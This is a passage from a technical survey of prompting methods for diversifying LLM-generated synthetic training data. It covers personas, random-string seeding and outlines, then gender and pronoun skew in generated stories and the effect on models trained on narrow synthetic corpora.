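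The wider vocabulary seems to have been more useful for training. On 1,214 queries written by people, the parser trained on plain queries had an F1 of 76.0%. Syntax instructions raised the F1 to 76.9%, personality cues to 78.0%, demographics to 79.2%, and personality, adjectives and syntax together to 79.6%. But the prompts differed in length, and the study had no control prompt with the same amount of neutral text.

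The test may also have undervalued syntax instructions. The human-written test queries averaged 14 words, while half of the queries that shoppers typed on the website had three words or fewer. Adding syntax instructions always made the synthetic queries more like the shoppers' queries.

### Asking for creativity, or for a long list

The simplest style instruction is a request to be creative. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) ended each prompt with a randomly chosen phrase, such as "Be creative" or "Be weird", or with nothing. They report that the phrases increased diversity in five of the nine parts of their dataset. Some of the increase may have come from varying the phrase between prompts rather than from asking for creativity.

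Moon and colleagues also tested prompts that other researchers had written to encourage creativity. On the task about unusual uses for objects, one of these raised diversity from 1.42 to about 5.2, twice as much as the evolved personas did. Adding the personas to this prompt raised diversity to 6.1, but the answers were then rated only 3.38 for usefulness, compared with 4.30 for the plain request. On a task that asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible, another creativity prompt scored 86.1, below the plain request's 89.1. That request already asks for variety, so a creativity prompt may have less to add.

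GenQA's main method is to have the generator write a long list and then use one item from it. In a test with colours, Chen and colleagues sent three kinds of prompt to Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1,000 times each:

1. A request for a random colour gave 33 different colours.
2. A request to list 100 colours and then repeat number N, with N drawn at random by a program, gave 383.
3. A request to go on and list 100 variants of the chosen colour, then repeat one of those by number, gave 782.

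A generator that names one colour tends to name a common one. When the program picks at random from a list, it is as likely to pick the 83rd colour as the first. The lists must also have changed between calls, because a single list of 100 colours could not have produced 383 different ones.

The prompt contains the number before the model writes the list, so the number might influence the order of the items. Chen and colleagues therefore tried letting the model choose from its own list when it wrote exam-style questions. The most varied questions still came from prompts with numbers supplied by the program. The method is also wasteful, since each call may produce a hundred items and use only one.

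Chen and colleagues used such prompts to generate most of GenQA, a dataset of 11 million questions with answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B on equal amounts of text from GenQA or from older synthetic datasets. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the models trained on GenQA scored 6.82 against 6.40 for UltraChat, and 6.67 against 6.65 for WizardLM. These results are weak evidence of how much a current generator would benefit, because the generator used, Gemini 1.0 Pro, is several generations old.

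### Random strings

In GenQA the program supplies the random number, but a model can also produce its own. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and then use it to make a choice. Suppose the model has to name a lighthouse keeper Elias, Thomas or Maren, and writes the string "k7S". The standard numerical codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 83, which add up to 245 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three. If the remainders 0, 1 and 2 stand for the three names in order, the model chooses Maren.

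A model may strongly prefer the name Elias, but it has no reason to prefer strings that lead to Elias. Its strings aren't perfectly random either, but adding up many characters evens out their biases. For each character i, let d_i be the total variation distance between the remainders it gives and an even spread, that is, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the characters are independent and the number of options M is prime, the distance of the final choice from an even spread is at most

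(√(M − 1) / 2) × Π_i 2d_i.

With three names and ten characters, each with a distance of 0.2, this is less than 0.0001. The guarantee fails if the characters are heavily biased or if the model uses only the first one.

Misaki and Akiba tested the method on five models with tasks such as simulating a coin that should land on heads 30% of the time. Without a string, GPT-4o scored exactly the same on this coin as a model that always answers "tails". With a string, the divergence from the target fell by 92%. Divergence fell in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task.

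The method is more relevant to open-ended requests, which come with no list of options, than to coin tosses, which a pipeline can do better with ordinary code. On NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model gives, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.7 distinct answers in eight tries with a plain request for variety, 5.6 when each try used a paraphrase of the question, and 6.2 with a random string. For most questions, the model wrote a list of possible answers and used the string to pick one, much as in GenQA. For creative requests, it more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details.

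The method depends on the model doing the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may be unable to do it.

### Memory across calls

Lingo and Chhajer, who found that a third of a model's later exam questions nearly duplicated earlier ones, designed Dynamic Context Evolution to give the pipeline a memory of the ideas it has already used. It combines three steps:

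1. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to propose the same idea, and the program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.
2. The program compares the embedding of each remaining idea with those of all accepted ideas, and discards it if any similarity exceeds 0.85.
3. The program rewrites the prompt for the next batch. The new prompt lists the ten latest ideas and five from crowded areas, shows how many ideas each category has, and adds one of four strategies, such as designing packaging that costs nothing to make.

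The share of near-duplicates between early and late batches fell to zero for exam questions, packaging ideas and writing prompts. The method guarantees this result, because its filter removes pairs with a similarity above 0.85, which is how the study defines near-duplicates. Removing duplicates without the other two steps also reduced the share to zero.

The share of ideas the filter rejects is better evidence that the changing prompts help. For exam questions, it fell from 15.5% to 8.1% when Lingo and Chhajer added the third step. For packaging ideas, it fell from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with GPT-5-mini.

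The other parts of the method look weaker. In the packaging runs, all the rejected ideas were near-duplicates, so the first step, the filter, apparently removed none. Without the filter, GPT-5-mini gave 85% of its ideas estimates of 10% or more. With it, the model either produced less obvious ideas or gave lower estimates. It also generated 707 category labels for about 950 packaging ideas, so the category counts can't have been a good guide to what was missing.

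### The methods on one scale

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these approaches on the same requests. They grouped the methods by whether each call used the same prompt, a different seed that didn't describe the text, or a different specification of the text. They tested two kinds of specification. For the keyword method, the model proposed four dimensions, such as tone and theme, with eight values for each, and a program selected combinations that differed as much as possible. For the outline method, the model wrote 20 short outlines in one call.

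GPT-5.3-Chat rated the 20 answers to each request for diversity and quality, both on scales from 1 to 10. These are averages over four generators (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-4B), with quality in brackets:

| Method | Stories | Arguments | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.7 (7.8) | 2.9 (7.1) | 2.4 (7.8) |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.7 (7.9) | 2.3 (7.2) | 2.8 (7.9) |
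| Random string | 3.3 (7.6) | 2.2 (7.2) | 3.6 (7.9) |
| Keywords | 6.2 (8.5) | 5.8 (7.6) | 7.2 (8.1) |
| Outlines | 7.8 (8.3) | 7.4 (7.6) | 8.2 (8.1) |

Outlines gave the most varied answers on all three tasks, and neither kind of specification lowered the average quality. Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, did no better than a plain request on stories and did worse on arguments.

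Random strings did better than the plain request only on poems. On NoveltyBench, where Misaki and Akiba had found a clear benefit, random strings reduced the number of distinct answers in 20 tries from 15.3 to 4.7 for GPT-5-mini and from 11.0 to 6.0 for Qwen3-4B.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the temperature of the baseline, the plain request. Misaki and Akiba used 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues used 1.0. When Misaki and Akiba raised theirs to 1.0, the string's advantage shrank from 1.5 distinct answers to 0.6. The models also differed. DeepSeek-R1 can work through the arithmetic in its long chains of reasoning, while Qwen3-4B is below the size at which Misaki and Akiba expect the method to work. These differences don't explain the drop for GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers.

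Zhang and colleagues found that almost none of the variety in the strings carried over to Qwen3-4B's poems, so even the poems' gain in variety may come from another part of the instruction.

The high scores for keywords and outlines also call for some caution. The keyword prompt required every chosen value to be clearly visible in the text, which makes differences easy for a judge to notice. The gain was smaller when measured with embeddings. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average distance between stories was 0.34 with keywords, the same as with a plain request, and 0.38 with outlines. The comparison also leaves out personas and memory across calls, and covers at most 50 answers per request. Keywords may have an advantage in a larger corpus, because four dimensions with eight values each allow 4,096 combinations.

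### Variety and fidelity

More varied text can be less representative of what it is supposed to describe. In the study by Moon and colleagues, five random personas were reasonably close to 59% of the people in the original collection. The five most widely separated personas from that collection were close to only 0.5%, and the evolved set to 0.2%. This may not matter to a developer who wants unusual ideas, but a corpus of customer letters written this way would mostly represent very rare kinds of customers.

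Prompts that increase diversity can also make answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a popular name for a baby boy in Papua New Guinea. With the plain request, the 20 answers included only two distinct ones, based on common English names such as John. With keywords or outlines, 18 to 20 were distinct. One answer gave Johan as a top-five name in a provincial census sample, and another gave Kambu as a ceremonial clan name from around Madang. The quality score covered coherence and relevance, and nobody checked whether the census sample or the clan name exists. Even a real name would be a wrong answer if it were rare, because the prompt asked for a popular one.

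Ventirozos and colleagues could check the car queries for such errors because they knew which settings each query should express. They examined 927 queries, about a tenth of a test set, that no parser had interpreted correctly. A panel of three models judged 37% of them unfaithful to their settings. The share was 28% for queries with personality cues alone and 42% for those with personality, adjectives and syntax together. These figures apply only to the hardest queries, and the panel was too strict. In a sample of 100 queries, it flagged 40, and one of the researchers agreed with 24 of those.

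Most of the errors were missing conditions. Instructions to write noun phrases or bare keywords encourage a generator to drop small words such as "under" and "from", which distinguish a maximum price from a minimum. Personas sometimes led Gemini to add the persona's home town and taste for low prices, so that settings with no price or location became a search for the cheapest Volvo near Doncaster. A parser trained on those settings and that search learns to ignore the town and the word "cheapest".

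Before training, a developer can catch many of these errors by comparing each query with its settings. The same check wouldn't work for the baby names, because that prompt contains no facts to compare the answers with.

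## How prompts change the pronouns in generated text

A prompt for a story about a mechanic usually doesn't specify the mechanic's gender. The first sentence or two of the generated story establish it, and this determines most of the later pronouns. A small change in a prompt can therefore change the pronoun counts of a whole corpus.

### One early choice, many pronouns

Once a story has introduced "a little girl named Lily", the model will almost certainly use "she" when it needs a pronoun for Lily. Thirty such pronouns together have at most about one bit of entropy, because the first makes the others predictable.

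Suppose a developer generates 1,000 stories. Each has 30 pronouns for its main character and 10 for minor characters, half of them feminine. A change to the prompt then raises the share of female main characters from 50% to 70%. In the table, "she" stands for all feminine pronouns and "he" for all masculine ones:

| Female main characters | "She" | "He" | Ratio of "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
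| 50% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 26,000 | 14,000 | 1.86 |
| 90% | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4.00 |

Changing the kind of main character in only 200 stories changes 6,000 pronouns and nearly doubles the ratio. Raising the share by another 20 points more than doubles the ratio again, so shares are easier to compare than ratios.

Pronoun counts are also noisier than their size suggests. A batch of 100 stories has 3,000 pronouns for main characters but only 100 independent choices of gender. If the true share of women is 50%, the share in a batch will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, which puts the ratio of female to male pronouns for main characters between about 0.67 and 1.5.

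Models don't always keep using the pronoun established earlier in a text. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) gave models a sentence that established a person's pronoun, then tested whether the models used the same pronoun in the next sentence. They did so most reliably for "he", less reliably for "she" and even less reliably for singular "they".

### Narrators and characters taken from the examples

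If the example stories in a prompt have first-person narrators, the generator may imitate them. In the corpus with 70% female main characters, the 30,000 pronouns for the main characters would then become "I", "me" and "my". Only the minor characters' pronouns would still show gender, so the ratio of female to male pronouns would fall from 1.86 to 1.00, although 70% of the narrators would still be women.

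*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) compares 206,226 stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from premises posted on a Reddit forum with 272,600 stories by the forum's users. GPT-3.5 mostly wrote in the third person, even when the premise used "I" or "you". People who answered those premises mostly wrote in the first person. When the premise was about a man or a woman in the third person, most of GPT-3.5's stories kept that gender, while people's stories varied more. This is the nearest evidence on how example stories affect pronouns, because no published experiment appears to have changed the narrators in an example set and counted the pronouns in the resulting stories.

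Examples might influence the choice of narrator more than premises do, because a model continues a premise but imitates an example. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and errors in matching pronouns to characters left many stories unclassified.

Examples can also pass on a character's gender. Assume, as with the complaint letters, that a generator follows one of its examples 60% of the time, and that it otherwise makes the main character female half the time. If every call uses the same three stories about girls as examples, 80% of main characters are female. If each call uses a new set of examples drawn from a gender-balanced pool, 50% of main characters are female.

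In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how the gender of the people in examples affected six models that process both images and text. In one task, a model was given a photograph of a person at work, such as a doctor, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" after the words "The doctor and". Without examples, the error rate of one model, MiniCPM, was 27.5 percentage points higher on pictures of women than on pictures of men. After eight examples that showed only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher on pictures of men.

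Examples of one gender usually shifted the pronouns in the other models' text in the same direction, and those in image captions too, though by less. The standard scores for caption quality hardly changed, so a developer would not have noticed the shift from them. The size of the effect on captions may not carry over to stories, because an open request for a story has no correct pronoun, unlike a photograph.

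Researchers have paid even less attention to the order of examples. Xiang and colleagues' balanced sets always began with a man and ended with a woman. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) compared different orders and found that randomly shuffling the examples reduced gender gaps the most. But in that test GPT-3 only had to identify whom a pronoun referred to, not write stories.

### Names, occupations and animals

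Words such as "king" or "princess" in a word list specify a character's gender, while other words only make one gender more likely. Even adding the surname "Smith" to the request made nearly all the doctors in Hedderich and colleagues' stories men.

Occupations have a large effect too. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a main character with a given occupation and a full name. Each model generated 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. The researchers used software to infer gender from the characters' names because they considered pronouns unreliable. Its classifications matched human labels in 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

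Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. Yet the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, resembled stereotypes. For every model, it was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed than to the gender makeup of the American workforce.

More recent models also generate mostly women for at least one prominent job. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to create a character who was a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model.

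Animal characters show the opposite pattern. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. They combined seven animals with four settings and two or three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times per model, which gave 23,800 short stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal:

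| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

More than half of the female characters were cats, and some other animals were almost never female. Among the 3,400 stories about each animal, the rabbit was female in 43, the dog in 19 and the bear in eight. A developer whose word list contained only rabbits, dogs and bears could therefore expect fewer than one story in a hundred to have a heroine.

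Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were one-sixth as likely as people to write a female character, but the ratio is closer to one-fifth when both complete the same version of the story. The 1,327 people, recruited through a data-journalism outlet, completed only the version in which the animal goes to a river, and 2.8% of the animals in the models' river stories were female. The models also used masculine pronouns less often than people did in the river stories, 31.6% of the time.

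Changing the setting moved the masculine share by up to 14 points, but the feminine share stayed between 1.6% and 2.8%. Temperature made little difference, though for most models it ranged only from 0.75 to 1.25.

### Trait words

Prompts for stories often specify a trait, such as "caring" or "aggressive". Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, adapted the TinyStories prompt to test 28 attributes. Psychologists associate 12 of them with men and 12 with women, and the other four are neutral. Five models wrote 148,082 children's stories with no attributes, one, two or six. The researchers then counted gendered words, including names and nouns as well as pronouns. The table gives the masculine share of those words, calculated from the gaps they report:

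| Model | No attribute | One | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71% | 62% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 63% | 64% |

In four of the five models that Masoudian and colleagues tested, adding feminine traits to the prompt lowered the masculine share, but adding masculine traits raised it above the level for the plain request. With GPT-4o, for example, the share was about 61% with one feminine trait and 76% with one masculine trait. These results contradict the study's conclusion that adding traits reduces the bias towards men whatever gender people associate with them. The smallest model is an exception to that conclusion, since it was nearly balanced to begin with.

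The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. For DeepSeek-R1 70B, the masculine share was 58% with feminine traits and 77% with masculine ones, yet the average over all single attributes was also 58%. If every attribute was equally common, the stories with neutral attributes would have to contain almost no masculine words. The direction of each trait's effect is more believable than the claim that any attribute helps, but it varied a good deal. Averaged over the models, stories moved in the direction of the stereotype only 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

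### The reader and the preceding sentence

A prompt may also specify whom a story is for. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models. The prompts varied the listener (a daughter or a son), the narrator (12 options, such as a grandmother) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). Compared with stories for daughters, stories for sons had 8.5% more words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, and 6.7% fewer related to warmth and relationships.

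The study didn't count pronouns or record the main character's gender. The other differences may arise because a model writes about a girl when the listener is a daughter, but these data can't show whether that is so. The word counts are also an imperfect measure of content. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for warmth but only 0.25 for agency.

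Even a pronoun that refers to someone else can affect which pronoun a model chooses. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun and asked them to choose a masculine or feminine one. In one sentence, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that someone has completed the repair, and the missing pronoun clearly refers to the mechanic. The researchers then added a sentence before it in which the mechanic tells the customer that "his" or "her" car will be ready in the morning. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

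All five models tended to repeat the gender of the earlier pronoun, and a feminine pronoun had more effect than a masculine one. In most of the models, that pronoun predicted the answer better than stereotypes about the job did. Unrelated sentences without pronouns usually had much less effect, except in Llama. Simple repetition didn't explain all the results, because in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers depended on the earlier pronoun in a way that a uniform shift couldn't account for.

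A stray "her" in the fixed part of a template might therefore bias the pronouns in every story in a corpus. But this is inferred from a task with only two permitted answers, and a model writing a story has many more ways to introduce a character.

Kumar and colleagues also reversed the order in which the prompt offered the two pronouns. When the prompt had no earlier sentence, this order generally predicted the models' answers better than stereotypes did. No published study appears to have reordered a word list and counted the pronouns in the resulting stories, so this result is the closest available evidence on list order.

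### Singular "they"

Many of these experiments can't detect singular "they" because they sort characters or words into male and female or permit only two answers. Finkley and colleagues looked for it in 23,800 stories and found that the models used "they" for a single character only twice, once for a human in a minor role. The usual neutral pronoun was "it", which would be unsuitable for most human characters.

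*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" in six open models. The prompts described a person only by a physical attribute, such as long hair. The researchers compared these prompts with versions that added an instruction, a reference to gender or both. On average, changing the wording moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of the continuations that began with "they" went on to specify a gender, so "they" rarely just postponed the choice of a gender.

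No one has measured how often current models use "they" for one person in ordinary stories about people. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) instead tests whether models interpret the word correctly. The best model it tested was less accurate on singular "they" than on plural "they".

### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models can't explain all the contradictions, because three of the experiments used GPT-4o and their results still conflicted. Its text included about 14 male animals for every female one. In children's stories whose prompts specified no attributes, 72% of its gendered words were masculine. In stories about occupations, it wrote mostly about women.

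The type of character is one likely reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training has pushed models towards female professionals, and note that men were the main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, an early model without such training. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training data, so comparing a base model with its own post-trained version would give much stronger evidence. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers also train models to avoid specifying gender. If that training focused on people, models might have kept an older preference for male animals, but nobody has tested this.

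Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. A story about a girl and her two brothers counts as female if researchers go by the main character's name, but it may contain more masculine words than feminine ones. The wording of the task also matters. Gao and Kreiss found that prompts resembling a test of gender bias get fewer answers with "he". *GenderBench* (2025), a collection of such tests, also found more female characters than male ones, and warns that models may treat men and women differently even in situations that seem alike. Pronoun counts from one kind of story therefore don't reliably predict those from another, even for the same model.

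### What a balanced total can hide

Suppose half the stories in a corpus are about nurses and half are about engineers. Women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers. Half of the main characters are therefore women, so the total looks balanced and the main character's gender has the maximum entropy of one bit. But 0.53 of that bit comes from the difference between the two occupations, and a reader who knows a character's job can guess the gender correctly 90% of the time.

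Raising the share of women in every occupation doesn't remove this pattern. If a new instruction makes the odds of a female character four times as high in both jobs, women become 97% of the nurses and 31% of the engineers. Their overall share rises to 64%, but the occupations stay in the same order when ranked by share of women, as they did in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected. A developer therefore needs the share for each occupation, animal or trait in the word list as well as the overall share.

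To break the link between job and gender, the program can draw each character's gender at random, separately from the occupation, and state it in the prompt. Even GPT-3.5 usually kept to a gender given in the premise. The character's behaviour may still follow stereotypes. Telling the generator to make half its characters women is unlikely to fix the skew, because each call is independent and can't balance its output against the others.

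The developer also has to choose the proportions. For American chief executives, Zheng and colleagues list three possible standards for the share of women: 33.0%, their share of people in the job; 49.8%, their share of the population; and 50%, an equal split. A generator that made 40% of its chief executives women would have too many by the first standard and too few by the other two. They argue that the choice of standard depends on the purpose of the text and can't be determined from a dataset. A corpus that simulates the current workforce would need the first figure, while children's stories meant to show who could hold the job might use one of the others.

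## What training on less diverse text does to a model

A model tends to learn the proportions a developer chooses for its training corpus. This applies to openings, names and topics as much as to the gender of chief executives.

### How a model learns the frequencies in its data

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the texts in the corpus more probable. The usual quantity to minimise is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to text y. If p(y) is the share of the corpus that consists of text y, this average equals

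−Σ_y p(y) log q(y) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

The first term is the entropy of the corpus, which training can't change. The second is the divergence of the model from the corpus, which is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every text. A model that fitted TinyStories perfectly would therefore use "once upon a time" in 59% of its stories. It would give no probability to stories missing from the corpus, because any probability given to them would leave less for the stories in it.

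Real models don't fit their data this closely, because they generalise and because a fine-tuned model keeps some of what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the same tendency. The better the models fitted the fine-tuning data, the less diverse their output was, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced diversity further.

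The effect also depends on whether the training data include the prompts. A downstream model trained on the texts alone learns the whole mixture, so its replies to a single request can show the variety that came from different prompts. A model trained on the texts together with their detailed prompts learns what to write for each prompt, and it may still write narrow text when a request lacks those details.

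Rare kinds of text can disappear from a synthetic corpus altogether. Suppose that 1% of real complaint letters are about a product recall. A generator sharpens the real proportions, raising each probability to a power γ and rescaling, much as preference training or a low temperature can do. If all other letters count as one type, a set of 1,000 letters would contain:

| γ | Share of recall letters | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of none |
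|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real proportions) | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1.5 | 0.10% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

With the real proportions, a developer needs about 300 letters for a 95% chance of including at least one about a recall. With γ = 2, the number rises to about 29,000. A classifier trained on a set without any such letters has no examples of them to learn from.

In 2023, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had ChatGPT write news articles on 26 topics with a plain prompt. According to a classifier, 68% were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. In a set of 9,000 articles, 0.69% is about 62, or fewer than three per topic on average. Real *New York Times* articles were also mostly about North America, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the imbalance.

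### Changing the data but not the prompts

The most direct test of this mechanism uses SimpleStories, a corpus that labels each story with its topic and other conditions from its prompt. Springer and colleagues selected subsets of about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics (entropies of 2.3, 3.8 and 5.6 bits). They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each subset, generated new stories and had another model label the topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics generated stories with less varied topics. Varying the number of author personas between 8, 12 and 23 had a similar effect. Since the subsets were equal in size and came from the same corpus, this is strong evidence that training on narrow data narrows a model's output.

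Springer and colleagues also found a way to weaken the effect. In pretraining, they put tags before each passage describing its topic, location and so on. In fine-tuning, they excluded the tags from the loss, so the model learned how to reply but largely kept its earlier probabilities for what to write about. When given a request, the model first writes tags, then a reply that matches them. On a test of story diversity, the base model scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the model with tags 8.30. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was nearly the same, at 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.3% with tags. But much of the benefit disappeared when the tags were missing from pretraining, so the method is of limited use to developers who can only fine-tune an existing model.

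Using several generators can also make a corpus more varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on answers written by one generator, four generators or people. It then measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' output was to the original model, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. For the 8-billion model, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one generator, 1.38 after training on four and 2.68 after training on human answers. Models trained on four generators also predicted unseen human answers better than models trained on one.

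These results have another possible explanation. The single generator was always a Llama model, like the models being trained, while the set of four included models from other companies. Text from one unrelated generator might have had much the same effect as text from four, but the study didn't test this.

In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) compared training on synthetic text from each of four models with training on a mixture from all four. They pretrained 350-million-parameter models on real text plus about five billion tokens of synthetic text, then measured average accuracy on eight tests of common sense and language understanding. Models trained on the mixture scored 51.7%, compared with 51.6% for text from GPT-4o, the best single source, and 50.9% for text from Mistral-7B, the worst. After fine-tuning, the scores were 53.0%, 52.9% and 52.2%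 respectively. Mixing therefore gave a small benefit, even though it replaced some of GPT-4o's text with text from weaker models.

A downstream model can also take on other traits of the model that generated its training data. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) call this passive inheritance in *LLM See, LLM Do*. It also affects models used as judges, which may come to favour the model that wrote their training data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuning reduced models' preference for their own text. The reduction was largest after training on human answers and smallest after training on answers from a single generator.

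Developers can also use inheritance deliberately, by sampling several texts and keeping those with a desired trait for training. The largest changes *LLM See, LLM Do* reports from this method are a 43% increase in lexical diversity, a 116% increase in length and a 40% reduction in toxicity. The method selects texts after generation, so these results don't show that a different prompt would have the same benefit.

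### Changing the prompts

Chen and colleagues also pretrained models on text from different prompts. To compare the corpora, they developed a cluster-based diversity score. A language model first draws up criteria for grouping texts, such as subject and style, from samples of the corpus. It then sorts ten random texts into clusters and checks whether each cluster makes sense. After 5,000 such rounds, the score is

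D = (1/N) Σ_i C_i / S_i,

where N is the number of rounds, C_i is the number of clusters in round i, and S_i is the number of texts per cluster. Five pairs give 5/2 = 2.5 for a round, ten separate clusters give 10, and one cluster of ten gives 0.1.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 textbook-style passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues combined each set with 34 billion tokens of real text and trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the mixture. The cluster score was higher with more topics, while the compression ratio and the share of distinct n-grams barely differed. It is unclear which difference between the sets raised the score. Repeated topics could hardly have affected it, because with 100,000 equally common topics, ten random texts include two on the same topic only about once in 2,200 rounds.

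Tripling the number of topics raised average accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. With 300,000 topics, accuracy was highest at 20 passages per topic and 0.2 to 0.6 points lower at 30. But more topics also meant more text, and Chen and colleagues repeated the smaller sets more often in training to give every set the same weight. The fairest comparison is between two sets of similar size: 300,000 topics with 10 passages each (1.7 billion tokens) and 100,000 topics with 30 each (1.5 billion). The set with more topics did between 0.2 points worse and 0.4 points better. Much of the benefit of more topics may therefore come from having more text.

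The second experiment varied the prompt while drawing on all 620,000 topics that Chen and colleagues had collected. One prompt specified only a topic and keywords. Others added a style, such as a blog post or an academic textbook, and then an intended reader, whom GPT-4o chose from a random set of personas. The last offered several topics to combine. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tests, in per cent:

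| Synthetic text | 350M | 350M, fine-tuned | 1.4B | 1.4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| Topic | 51.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Topic and style | 51.8 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| Topic, style and persona | 51.9 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Several topics, style and persona | 51.7 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 60.6 |

Adding both styles and personas to topics raised the result by 0.5 to 1.7 points. In three of the four columns, this was less than the gain from first adding topic-based synthetic text. Offering several topics lowered both the cluster score and accuracy, perhaps because GPT-4o kept using similar combinations.

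In every column, accuracy rose when the prompt added a style and rose again when it added a persona, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the individual differences are small. One of the eight tests, COPA, has only 100 questions, so three more right answers raise the average by nearly 0.4 points. The prompt with personas also produced 24% more text than the prompt with topics alone.

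Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of varying a prompt's conditions more directly. Their method, AttrPrompt, uses a program to add randomly chosen attribute values to a request. For a news article, the attributes are subtopic, location, style and length. In one test, they fixed one attribute at a single value, varied the others, and generated 50 texts per category. Most of the fixed values lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of a classifier trained on the texts. They then combined the best-performing value of each attribute into a single prompt. A classifier trained on texts from this prompt did much worse than one trained on texts generated with random values, though the test used small datasets and older models.

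With full-sized datasets, the classifiers had these F1 scores, in per cent:

| Training text | News | Amazon reviews | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.2 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 41.3 |
| Random attributes, unfiltered | 80.9 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 44.8 |
| Random attributes, filtered | 82.3 | 65.7 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| Real text | 81.0 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 63.3 |

Raising the temperature with the plain prompt didn't significantly improve its results. On Amazon reviews, AttrPrompt matched the plain prompt's results at 5% of the ChatGPT cost.

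A single diversity score for the news corpus would have been misleading. Random attributes lowered the average similarity between articles on the same topic from 0.57 to 0.47, but raised it across the whole corpus from 0.14 to 0.18, perhaps because articles on different topics now shared locations and styles. Variety within topics was probably more useful to the classifier, which had to recognise each topic in many forms.

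Topics, styles, personas and attributes are conditions that a program can fill in. The evidence on examples and word lists is weaker and comes mainly from the classifier tests described in earlier sections. In those tests, random examples did about as well as elaborate selections, and taboo words sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Correctness, fit and narrow tasks
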